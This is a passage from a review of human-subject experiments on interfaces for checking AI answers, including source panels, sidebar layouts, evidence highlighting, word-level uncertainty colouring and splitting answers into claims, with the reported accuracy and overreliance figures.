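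The other remedy showed the explanation and the passages together. Accuracy was 43% when the explanation was wrong, compared with 54% with passages alone, and people took slightly longer. Groups of 16 are too small to establish that adding an explanation to the passages does harm. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they added explanations to sources.

A larger experiment had more favourable results for the combination. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight fact-checking claims. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

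In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Kim and colleagues saw far less checking with links. Having the documents in the same window probably helped, because people did not have to leave the page. But the task also differed. Its instructions made checking central by asking people to decide whether to use the system's verdict or do more research before releasing an assessment.

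People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. They used 39.5% of incorrect verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when given an explanation of uncertainty and 35.5% when given neither. These differences were not significant, so there was no clear sign that explanations increased overreliance. The explanations referred to specific parts of the documents, which may have helped people notice when the explanations were wrong about the evidence.

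Explanations reduced checking. Without one, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. With longer documents, that drop might have done more harm. Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many more errors people caught because of them. People might also choose "do more research" because they lack information, so that choice doesn't necessarily mean they identified an error.

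The researchers removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to judge reliability from the writing instead. Some found passages with statistics more credible, although unreliable sources can also contain statistics. A panel that shows an extract should therefore also show who published it.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) suggests why evidence and explanations have different effects. It measures how well an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and concludes that helping them do this better requires outside information suited to the subject. A model's explanation may lack or misreport that information.

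Selected evidence may also help people check the work of web agents. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a system that extracts evidence for an agent's answer and lets the user explore it. People checked answers more efficiently with it than with a baseline interface. The share who submitted the right answer rose from 89.3% to 96.4% when the agent was right, and from 60.7% to 67.9% when it was wrong. The overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the results showed no sign of the trade-off in the CSIRO experiment, where explanations helped with right answers and hurt with wrong ones.

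### Where the source text goes on the screen

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine assistants in July 2025. All nine placed references within the answer, six also used a sidebar, and five also used a footer. Seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference. These designs have probably changed since. In a small test, 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from each assistant, and their hover and click rates stayed below 25% for all nine.

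*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested the effect of layout by changing only where the source information appeared. Each source had a card with its title, website and a short extract. The 372 participants used an assistant to research and write an essay on universal health care, social media regulation or gene editing in human embryos, eggs or sperm. They had to exchange at least four messages with the assistant and cite at least four sources.

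The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four layouts. The collapsible layout hid the cards until the person opened a list. The hover layout showed a card when the person pointed at a citation mark. The footer layout showed all the cards below each response. The aligned sidebar showed them next to the text, each as level with its citation as possible.

Keeping the cards level is difficult when citations are close together, because the cards would overlap. The sidebar software chooses the card positions that minimise:

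sum of *w* × (*y* − *t*)²

Here *y* is the card's position, *t* is the position level with its citation, and *w* is the weight given to aligning that card. The cards must stay in order with a minimum gap between them. Suppose two citations are 40 pixels apart, their cards are each 100 pixels tall, and the minimum gap is 10 pixels. The centres of the cards must be at least 110 pixels apart, so if both cards have the same weight, the software moves the upper one up by 35 pixels and the lower one down by 35.

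As the person scrolls, the software gives more weight to cards near the middle of the screen, so that most of the displacement falls on cards out of view. If an answer cites a source several times, the card's target position is a weighted average of all the mentions, with each counting about 55% as much as the one before. The card can therefore end up level with none of them. For example, if a source is cited 200 and 800 pixels down the page, the target is about 413 pixels down.

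The layouts changed how people looked at sources, as the averages per person show.

| Average per person | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers over citation marks | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Visits to a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total seconds reading sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
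| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People hovered over far more cards when the cards were always visible. Some hovers may have been accidental, because visible cards take up more of the screen and a mouse can cross them on its way elsewhere. People visited the sources most often in the collapsible layout, which displayed the least. Reading a card seems to satisfy some of the curiosity that would otherwise lead to a click. That saves time if the extract contains the relevant evidence, but a reader who stops at a misleading extract will not discover the problem.

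After adding a citation, people with hover cards often went straight back to writing, while people with the sidebar more often looked at other sources. After writing, people with the sidebar looked at a source next 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsible layout.

None of this had a significant effect on trust, on how transparent people found the assistant, or on their confidence in their essays. He and Liu conclude that designers can make sources more prominent, or checking more demanding, without losing users' trust. The result supports that only weakly, because it does not rule out a modest loss. Stable trust also doesn't mean people trusted the assistant the right amount.

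When the assistant supplied few citations, sidebar users' essays scored lower for critical thinking than those of collapsible-layout users, but their relative scores rose as the number of citations grew. In the published estimates, the sidebar group scored 0.36 points lower at zero citations and gained 0.02 points on the collapsible group with each citation, so the two groups' scores would be equal at about 18 citations. That figure is only a rough guide because the coefficients are heavily rounded. The average participant saw about 26 citations over the whole conversation.

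He and Liu suggest that the sidebar acts as an external memory, so people don't have to remember which source contained what. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign the number of citations. It depended partly on what people asked and how long they continued, so people who drew many citations from the assistant may have differed in other ways. A language model also scored the essays for qualities such as combining sources and avoiding logical fallacies. Most importantly, the task was to write an argument, and the assistant's answers contained no planted errors, so a higher essay score does not show that the writer would have noticed a false claim.

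A prominent sidebar may make an assistant more persuasive. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports an earlier, similar experiment with 394 people, including a group that saw no sources. People with the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the policy they were writing about than that group did, while the other three layouts had no significant effect. This was one significant result among many tests, so it needs confirmation. Clicks were rare in this experiment too, averaging less than one per person in every layout. Most people who looked at a source saw only its card, and had to work out for themselves which words in the extract supported which part of the answer.

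## Highlighting the evidence that supports an answer

An evidence highlight links a phrase in the answer to the source text said to support it, either by giving both the same colour or by lighting up one when the reader points at the other. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), in which people checked summaries against their sources, found that locating the relevant passage took the most time. A highlight can remove much of that search. But readers may also take the colour as a sign that the answer is correct, when it only means that software has paired two pieces of text.

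### How software links two phrases

Some software compares meanings once the answer is complete. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a viewer for summaries of medical records. Clicking a summary sentence opens the clinical note at the matching sentence. The software converts each sentence into a list of numbers and scores each pair of lists, *a* and *b*, by cosine similarity:

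similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. The viewer picks the highest-scoring sentence in the note and classifies the match as "verified" if it scores at least 0.70, a threshold the team set by reviewing examples.

Similar sentences can contradict each other. "A child's ticket costs $30" and "A child's ticket costs $20" differ by one digit and would probably score well above 0.70. The viewer also shows only one source sentence, even when the summary combines several. The 46 clinicians who tried the viewer gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100, but the researchers did not measure whether it helped them catch errors.

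Other systems use a language model to find the passage that supports each claim. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) presents a system that guarantees each link leads to a real extract, and lists ways the extract can still fail to support the sentence. For example, the claim may misrepresent the passage, or the software may match a quotation to the wrong occurrence of the same words. The length of the highlight also matters. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that a whole paragraph can contain a lot of irrelevant text, while a short extract may leave out its subject. If a panel highlighted only "$20" on the aquarium's price page, the family could not tell whether that was the price for a child or a pensioner.

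### Highlighted chain of thought

A model can also mark the links as it writes. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces on the way to its answer. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, introduced highlighted chain of thought, which ties that reasoning to facts in the user's question. It works as follows:

1. The prompt gives the model eight worked examples and an instruction to tag facts in the same way.
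2. The model restates the question and puts a numbered tag around each key fact, meaning a phrase without which nobody could answer the question.
3. The model writes its reasoning and puts the same number around each phrase that uses that fact.
4. The interface hides the tags and gives each number a colour, so that a fact has the same colour in the question and the answer.

Suppose the family's question mentions two adults, four visits and a $40 adult ticket. The model could tag all three facts and colour them in both the question and the calculation "2 × $40 × 4 = $320". If it then guessed $30 for the child, correct tagging would leave the $30 uncoloured because nothing in the question matches it. The family would have to notice one uncoloured number in a mostly coloured sum.

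Nguyen and colleagues tested the highlights on 63 students, who each judged whether 10 answers were correct. The questions involved arithmetic or reading a passage, and half the answers in the pool were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see either highlighted answers or the same answers without highlights. Students had two minutes per question and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

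With highlights, average time fell from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds and accuracy on right answers rose from 78.8% to 84.5%, but the error detection rate fell from 72.2% to 54.8%. Both right and wrong answers had highlights, so students could not tell them apart by the presence of highlights alone.

Some of the wrong answers that students accepted show how this can happen. One question asked how many field goals a kicker scored in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two, missed a third described as "game-ending", and answered two. The same model chose the facts to highlight and wrote the answer, so the field goal it missed was not highlighted either. In another case the highlights were correct, but the model did not subtract a youth club's contribution from the cost of a festival. In a third, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights that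 link numbers to the question don't reveal a skipped step or a multiplication error.

### Whether the highlights are worth having

The highlights raise accuracy on right answers by *g* = 5.7 points and lower detection of wrong answers by *h* = 17.4 points. By the break-even formula, they improve overall accuracy only when the assistant is right more than 17.4 / (5.7 + 17.4), or about 75%, of the time. For the explanations that Kim and colleagues tested, the break-even point was 29%. The table applies the students' average rates to 1,000 answers.

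| Share of answers that are right | Highlights | Overall accuracy | Errors missed per 1,000 answers | Right answers rejected per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 75.5% | 139 | 106 |
| 50% | Yes | 69.7% | 226 | 78 |
| 75% | No | 77.2% | 69 | 159 |
| 75% | Yes | 77.1% | 113 | 116 |
| 90% | No | 78.2% | 28 | 191 |
| 90% | Yes | 81.5% | 45 | 140 |

When an assistant is right 90% of the time, highlights raise readers' overall accuracy by about 3 points because readers reject 51 fewer correct answers. But readers also miss 45 errors instead of 28, so the gain disappears if missing an error is about three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

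The group averages also suggest that students became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to accept both. By a rough calculation from those averages, sensitivity (*d′*) fell from about 1.39 to 1.14, and the criterion rose from 0.11 to 0.45.

The evidence for the loss of detection is stronger than the evidence for the gain on right answers. If the published spreads are standard deviations across students, and the two groups were about equal in size, the 5.7-point gain is smaller than its standard error of about 6.2 points, while the 17.4-point loss is about 2.6 times its standard error. If the true gain were zero, the highlights would save time but would not improve overall accuracy at any value of *p*.

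The scoring rule is another reason to doubt the gain. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a judgement that the answer was wrong. This lowered slow readers' scores on right answers and raised them on wrong ones, and students without highlights were slower. If only those students ran out of time, timeouts on about 7% of right answers would explain the whole gain. Explaining the whole loss would require timeouts on about 38% of wrong answers, which is unlikely given an average time of 62 seconds and a limit of 120.

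Tagging also makes the model more accurate, which could offset some of the harm. On four sets of arithmetic problems, the average accuracy of five models rose from 87.5% to 90.2%. But at the students' detection rates, missed errors would still rise from about 35 to 44 per 1,000 answers. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, were from 2024, and newer ones may gain less from tagging.

### Traceable text

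An earlier experiment, reported in *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), had a much better result. Readers saw an AI-written summary of a medical note beside the note. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note, and vice versa.

GPT-4 wrote each summary, split it into small claims, and then searched the note for the passage behind each claim. When medical experts checked 159 of these links, they found that 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning and 12 were wrong. Many of the wrong links came from errors in the summary. A wrong claim could still have a useful link, because the closest passage in the note might contradict it. One summary included the claim that the doctor had requested tests to monitor blood pressure, but the linked passage described the patient's hypertension as stable and contained no request for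 such tests. If the model found no related passage, it left the claim uncoloured.

The researchers analysed results from 20 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council. Each person answered four questions, two with the links and two without, about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. Every question had five options, and people had to select all the correct ones and no others. The questions were deliberately designed so that people had to notice that the summary and note disagreed and work out which to believe.

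People answered 12.5% of these questions correctly without links (5 of 40) and 70% with them (28 of 40). The average time was 2.9 minutes without links and 1.8 minutes with them. When experts had already corrected the summaries, accuracy was 75% without links and 90% with them, but this difference was not statistically significant. People were no more confident in their answers when they had links.

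This task was closer to correcting an answer than to accepting or rejecting one, because people had to find the right information. But each question was about the subject of the error, so the error was easier to notice than it would be in everyday reading. The notes were also short, typically about 300 words. The study provides good evidence that links help people resolve a disagreement in a short document, but weaker evidence that they help people discover one unprompted.

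### Later tests of highlighted evidence

Two of the same researchers worked on *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which applied the idea to scientific papers. Readers could select a claim in an AI answer and see supporting and contradicting extracts in different colours. A button opened the paper at the highlighted passage. Fifteen students spent ten minutes checking one claim with this tool and ten minutes checking another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers and linked to passages in them. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence.

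A grader who did not know which tool people had used gave their rewritten claims an average of 4.00 for overall quality with the highlights and 2.87 with the chatbot, and 4.13 and 3.07 for factual correctness. These scores directly measure how well people corrected the claims, which few studies of panels do. However, the tool also sorted the evidence and explained each extract, so the highlighting may account for only part of the gain. The results also come from only one grader and two claims.

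In other experiments, highlighting made little difference. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed people hospital discharge instructions beside an AI-written version, which was either accurate or altered in several places. Some participants saw key parts of the AI version in bold. The bold text had no significant effect on trust among 338 students or 563 online workers, even though it marked all six alterations for the online workers.

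The bold text drew attention to the AI's words without showing readers where to look in the original. The experiments measured trust rather than error detection, and the published analysis did not test whether bold text affected trust differently for accurate and altered versions. If it raised trust in one and lowered it in the other, the average could show neither effect.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave a verdict, which was right 80% of the time, and in some conditions also highlighted the parts of the praise that met the standard. The highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance. People also took longer with them, at 11 to 13 seconds per reply compared with 6 or 7 for the verdict alone. The replies took only seconds to judge,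 so highlights could save little search time.

The type of error may explain why these highlights did not increase overreliance. In three quarters of the wrong verdicts, the model rejected praise that was good. Because the highlights marked only what met the standard, the model presumably had little to mark in those cases. By contrast, in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, wrong answers came with coloured facts that seemed to support them.

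### Why the results differ

The studies differed in several ways, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered most. One likely factor is whether the highlight directs readers to the source. With traceable text, people had to hover over a phrase to see its link, and their attention then moved to the note, where they had to find the answer. In highlighted chain of thought, the colours were already on the screen and students only had to judge the answer right or wrong, so they could see that the colours matched and accept the answer without rereading the question. Matching words can also be persuasive in themselves. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people tested a tool that extracts evidence for AI answers, and one said that evidence sharing keywords with the question and answer "feels more trustworthy".

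Who chooses the highlights, and when, may also matter. In highlighted chain of thought, the model picks out the facts before it reasons, so overlooking a fact at the start can affect both the reasoning and the highlighting. In traceable text, GPT-4 also chose the links, but in a separate step after writing the summary, so it had a chance to find a passage that contradicted its own claim.

A model's choice of evidence does not always mislead people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked sentences written by Google's Gemini, some with help from an AI fact-checker. On sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, some workers saw only its search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, these workers were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers with no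 help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for workers with no help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Workers who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided workers when the verdict was wrong.

That suggests that people whose job is checking, at least, should see the evidence before the assistant's conclusion. But the benefit may not last. In a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced it.

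Finally, readers need a way to see what is missing. An uncoloured claim can alert them to missing support, but only if the software colours nearly everything else. Omissions are harder to show because the answer contains no phrase to highlight. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. The evidence on this is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements.

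Traceable text let readers hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary covered, so they could check the remaining text for anything important the summary had left out. Kambhamettu and colleagues did not test this feature separately, and two participants mentioned wanting to understand passages that the summary had omitted.

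## Colouring the words and claims that may be wrong

In the aquarium example, an uncertainty highlight might show the guessed $30 for the child's ticket in red, so a family who suspected nothing would know where to look. But this works only if the red marks the errors and the family can do something useful in response.

### How software estimates doubt

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each point it gives every possible next piece a probability, and software can record the probability of the piece that the model chose, usually as a logarithm. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these records into a score for each word:

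doubt = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's pieces)

Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.4. The log probability is about −0.92, and exp(−0.92) is 0.4, so the doubt score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, or 60%. For a word in one piece, the formula subtracts the probability from 1.

Suppose the model writes "toddler" as "todd" and "ler", with probabilities of 0.25 and 1. The log probabilities are −1.39 and 0, their average is −0.69, and the doubt score is 50%. But the model gave the whole word only a 25% chance, so including the certain second piece in the average understates the doubt. This may matter because *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that a small model's uncertainty on trivia questions peaked at the first piece of the answer. Uncertainty at that piece separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, while uncertainty at the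 second and third pieces did much worse.

An improbable word is not necessarily false, because its probability depends on wording as well as fact. After "A child's ticket", the model might give "costs" a probability of 0.5 and "is" 0.4. Either verb could be part of a true sentence, but "costs" would get a doubt score of 50%. If the model had learned an outdated price from many web pages, it might give the wrong price, "30", a probability of 0.95, which would produce a doubt score of only 5%. The panel would then colour "costs" but not the wrong price.

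Software can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This needs no access to word probabilities and works for a whole answer or a single step, but the percentages tend to be too high. Or it can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If ten runs give $30 six times, $20 three times and $25 once, the agreement on $30 is 60%. Software can group answers by meaning, so that "costs $30" and "is $30" count as the same. But repeated runs take more computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

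A doubt score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the claims given a score of 30% are wrong. Raw scores often need adjusting to be well calibrated. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model for this purpose on 7,059 words, sentences and longer passages from 150 AI answers. GPT-5.4 had labelled these items using web searches. The statistical model used signals recorded while the assistant was writing to estimate the chance that each item had factual support.

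### Doubt about the answer, the step or the word

Villavicencio and her or his colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of how finely a panel should display doubt.

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 Americans without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, along with fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They randomly assigned people to four groups of 48. The first group saw no uncertainty display. The second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram of the argument with a stated uncertainty for each step. The fourth saw the answer's words on a red background that darkened as the uncertainty score rose. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

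| Doubt shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 48.3% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 48.1% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 42.7% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The figures come from separate statistical models, so the columns do not combine exactly. Neither overall accuracy nor the time people took differed significantly between the groups.

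Colouring words raised agreement with the assistant from 67.4% to 73.0%, which the researchers report as an odds ratio of 1.62 (a ratio of 1 would mean no difference). Agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. By a rough calculation from the group averages, sensitivity (*d′*) rose only slightly, from 0.90 to 1.02, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.70. The colours therefore seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept answers. The researchers suggest that the colours provided local reassurance, perhaps because a few red words make the uncoloured ones look safe. The result only just reached statistical significance and was one of many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

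The step diagram had no clear effect on agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no display of doubt (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2% (odds ratio 0.81). The exact size of the drop in link use is unclear, because the paper also gives link-use rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which cannot average 31.8%.

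People with the diagram still searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%). Aiming their searches better may be why they caught about as many errors as people with no display, even though they checked less. Their confidence in their own answers was also lower by 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for people who saw the bar.

The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word colours came from probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used the model's stated uncertainty, and only the diagram rearranged the answer into an argument. The experiment therefore compares three complete designs and cannot isolate the effect of detail.

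### The cost of rejecting good advice

In an earlier experiment, Bo and colleagues found that uncertainty highlights made people more cautious. The highlights coloured a word red if its log probability was below −1 (a doubt score above 63%) and pink if it was between −1 and −0.5 (a doubt score between 39% and 63%). Other participants saw a fixed reminder to verify the advice, or advice that gave the reasoning but left the answer implicit. The table shows how people responded when advice on law-school admission questions differed from their first answer.

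| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertainty highlights | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

With highlights, people rejected wrong advice 18 percentage points more often but followed right advice 14 points less often. The drop in following right advice was not statistically significant by itself. If both changes are real, highlights improve overall accuracy only when the advice is right in fewer than 18 / (18 + 14), or about 56%, of disagreements.

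Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of following good advice to following bad advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. That result comes from two questions, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer.

The drawback was clearer when people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. With highlights, the share who fully adopted an estimate better than their own fell from 47% to 30%. Leaving the answer implicit reduced the share who moved at all towards a better estimate from 91% to 67%, but it also raised the share who ignored a worse one from 15% to 43%.

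Highlights also did not help people judge their own decisions. On the law-school questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than did people who saw it without highlights.

### Colours that people like

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) asked 104 employees of a technology company to rate ways of colouring an answer about Beyoncé's films. The researchers wrote the answer, made about half of it wrong, and assigned the factuality scores by hand, so the colours were accurate by design.

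Trust in the system averaged 2.63 on a seven-point scale for the plain answer and between 3.21 and 3.62 for the six versions with factuality scores. Three of the six also made accuracy seem easier to assess, with ratings of up to 4.88, compared with 4.29 for the plain answer. Source attributions, which linked the answer to sentences in a source, raised trust to 3.40 when shown as reference numbers and 3.23 when shown as highlights. However, both made accuracy seem harder to assess, with a rating of 3.81.

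These results don't measure how well people detect errors, because participants never had to accept, reject or correct a claim. Participants also always saw the plain version first. The higher trust may have been reasonable, since a system that flags its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't. The 87 people who had doubted the plain answer tended to trust the system more after seeing the scores, while the 17 who had thought it accurate tended to trust it less. But real scores contain mistakes, and the study cannot show how people would respond to them.

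### Where colour helped

The best result for uncertainty highlights comes from a shopping task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 120 people used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group saw measurements in red when the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the remaining measurements in green, and a third saw no colours.

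The tool was mostly right on the first two comparisons, and all three groups did well. It often gave a wrong measurement on the last one, where only 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw red and green. Many people who saw red asked the tool again. The three groups did not differ significantly in how reliable they rated the tool.

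The experiment's design favoured the colours, because the researchers had put the correct measurements in a hidden instruction for every query except the first one in the last comparison. Low confidence therefore coincided with errors, and a second query would usually produce the right figure. The experiment shows that people can use a good warning, but not that word probabilities will provide one. The researchers had to use GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide word probabilities for the newer GPT-3.5 at the time.

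Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, used colour for a narrower check of quotations. Their assistant helped 26 creative professionals develop climate stories from a library of 162 documents. Software compared each quotation in the assistant's answers with the source text and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the document at that point.

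The yellow and red warnings were usually right. Of 84 quotations the software flagged, 79 were faulty: 37 were invented, 36 had the wrong source and 6 were paraphrases. The researchers did not check the 1,256 green quotations, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

People hovered over citations or quotations 21.4 times on average with the colours, compared with 3.5 without them. The increase is partly because the plain version had no interactive quotations to hover over. Still, people hovered over each poorly matched quotation about four times as often as over each well-matched one. The number of documents they opened rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, but the study did not measure whether people removed the faulty quotations. A green underline means only that the words appear in the source, and one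 participant found answers about hydrogen misleading and factually wrong.

### Why colour helps in some tasks and not others

Three of these experiments measured what people did with both right and wrong answers. Their measures differ, so the table is more useful for comparing the direction of the effects than their size.

| Experiment | What the colour marked | What a doubtful reader could do | Success when the assistant was wrong | Success when it was right |
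|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Key measurements | Ask again and get the right figure | Rose from 26% to 53–58% | High with or without colour |
| Bo and colleagues | Words throughout an argument | Keep their own first answer | Rose from 44% to 62% | Fell from 66% to 52% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Words throughout a medical answer | Open links or search the web | Fell from 48% to 43% | Rose from 83% to 89% |

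What people could do about a warning depended on the task. In the car task, the red colouring showed them which number to check, and they could easily run another query. On the law-school questions, they could only fall back on their own first answers, which were right 36% of the time. On the medical questions, they could search outside sources, but this did not always help. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

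The studies also differed in how well their doubt scores were calibrated. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the quality of their doubt scores, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of current systems. Bo and colleagues manipulated some of the advice to make it wrong, so its word probabilities may have had little to do with doubt about the answer.

Even a fairly good warning can produce many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 10% of an assistant's claims are wrong, and software colours red 60% of the wrong claims and 20% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would colour 60 wrong ones and 180 correct ones, so a reader who rejected every red claim would discard three correct claims for every wrong one. A reader who checked only the red claims would miss 40 of the 100 errors. Quotation checks avoid much of this problem because comparing two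 pieces of text is easier than estimating whether a claim is true.

People also have to guess what a colour means. Participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues knew that red meant uncertain, but not that the colours came from word probabilities. In *HILL*, Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) showed nine people early designs with confidence scores, and some assumed that the score combined the number and quality of the sources with the number of uncertain passages. Such guesses matter because, as Warren and colleagues found, confidence labels affect how accurate an answer seems even when the labels are unrelated to its accuracy.

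Colour may be more useful if it marks what the reader is likely to need to change. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code that the model had given a low probability.

### Ranking and explaining the doubts

Mei and colleagues built a system that lists the most doubtful items first, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used it to review a long answer before passing the answer to a teammate. They reviewed another answer in which each sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. They could make only five checks per answer.

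People took 22.3 minutes on average with the ranked list and 28.8 with the labels. Of their five checks, they used an average of 0.13 on items without errors with the list, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with the list and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant. Since nearly every item they checked from the list contained an error, they must have missed roughly a quarter of the errors in the items they checked.

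The list also drew attention away from what it left out. Six people worried that it broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said of an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

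## Opening an answer claim by claim

A ranked list of doubts can draw readers' attention away from whatever it leaves out. A panel can instead cover the whole answer by splitting it into claims, single statements that a person can check separately, and showing the evidence for and against each claim beneath it. The panel can also list relevant points in the sources that the answer omits. Both features depend on a chain of automatic steps, and a mistake in an early step carries through to what the reader sees.

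### Splitting the answer

Suppose the assistant tells the family: "The family pass costs $300. Day tickets are $40 for adults and $30 for your older child, so it saves you $140 over four visits." The software asks a language model to rewrite this as a list:

- The aquarium's annual family pass costs $300.
- An adult day ticket at the aquarium costs $40.
- A day ticket for a five-year-old at the aquarium costs $30.
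- The family pass saves two adults and two children, aged five and two, $140 over four visits.

The model has separated the statements and added context, for example by replacing "it" with "the family pass". *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) calls these steps decomposition and decontextualization. Without the added context, "it saves you $140" could match a passage about a different pass.

Models make few mistakes when splitting an answer into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages. In five, the claim differed slightly in meaning from the original, and in three the model had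 not split the passage fully.

Deciding how finely to split is harder. When a statement with several parts stays whole, a checker may accept it on partial evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this repeatedly among its errors. For example, a page listing only the adult price might count as support for both ticket prices. Splitting too finely produces trivial claims, such as "The aquarium sells day tickets". *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites evidence that these inflate the share of claims that pass, so an answer can look well supported because the software has added obvious claims.

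Splitting sentences also makes a checker stricter. Suppose a sentence passes only if all its pieces pass, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported pieces. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly reject 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of fully supported sentences with four pieces.

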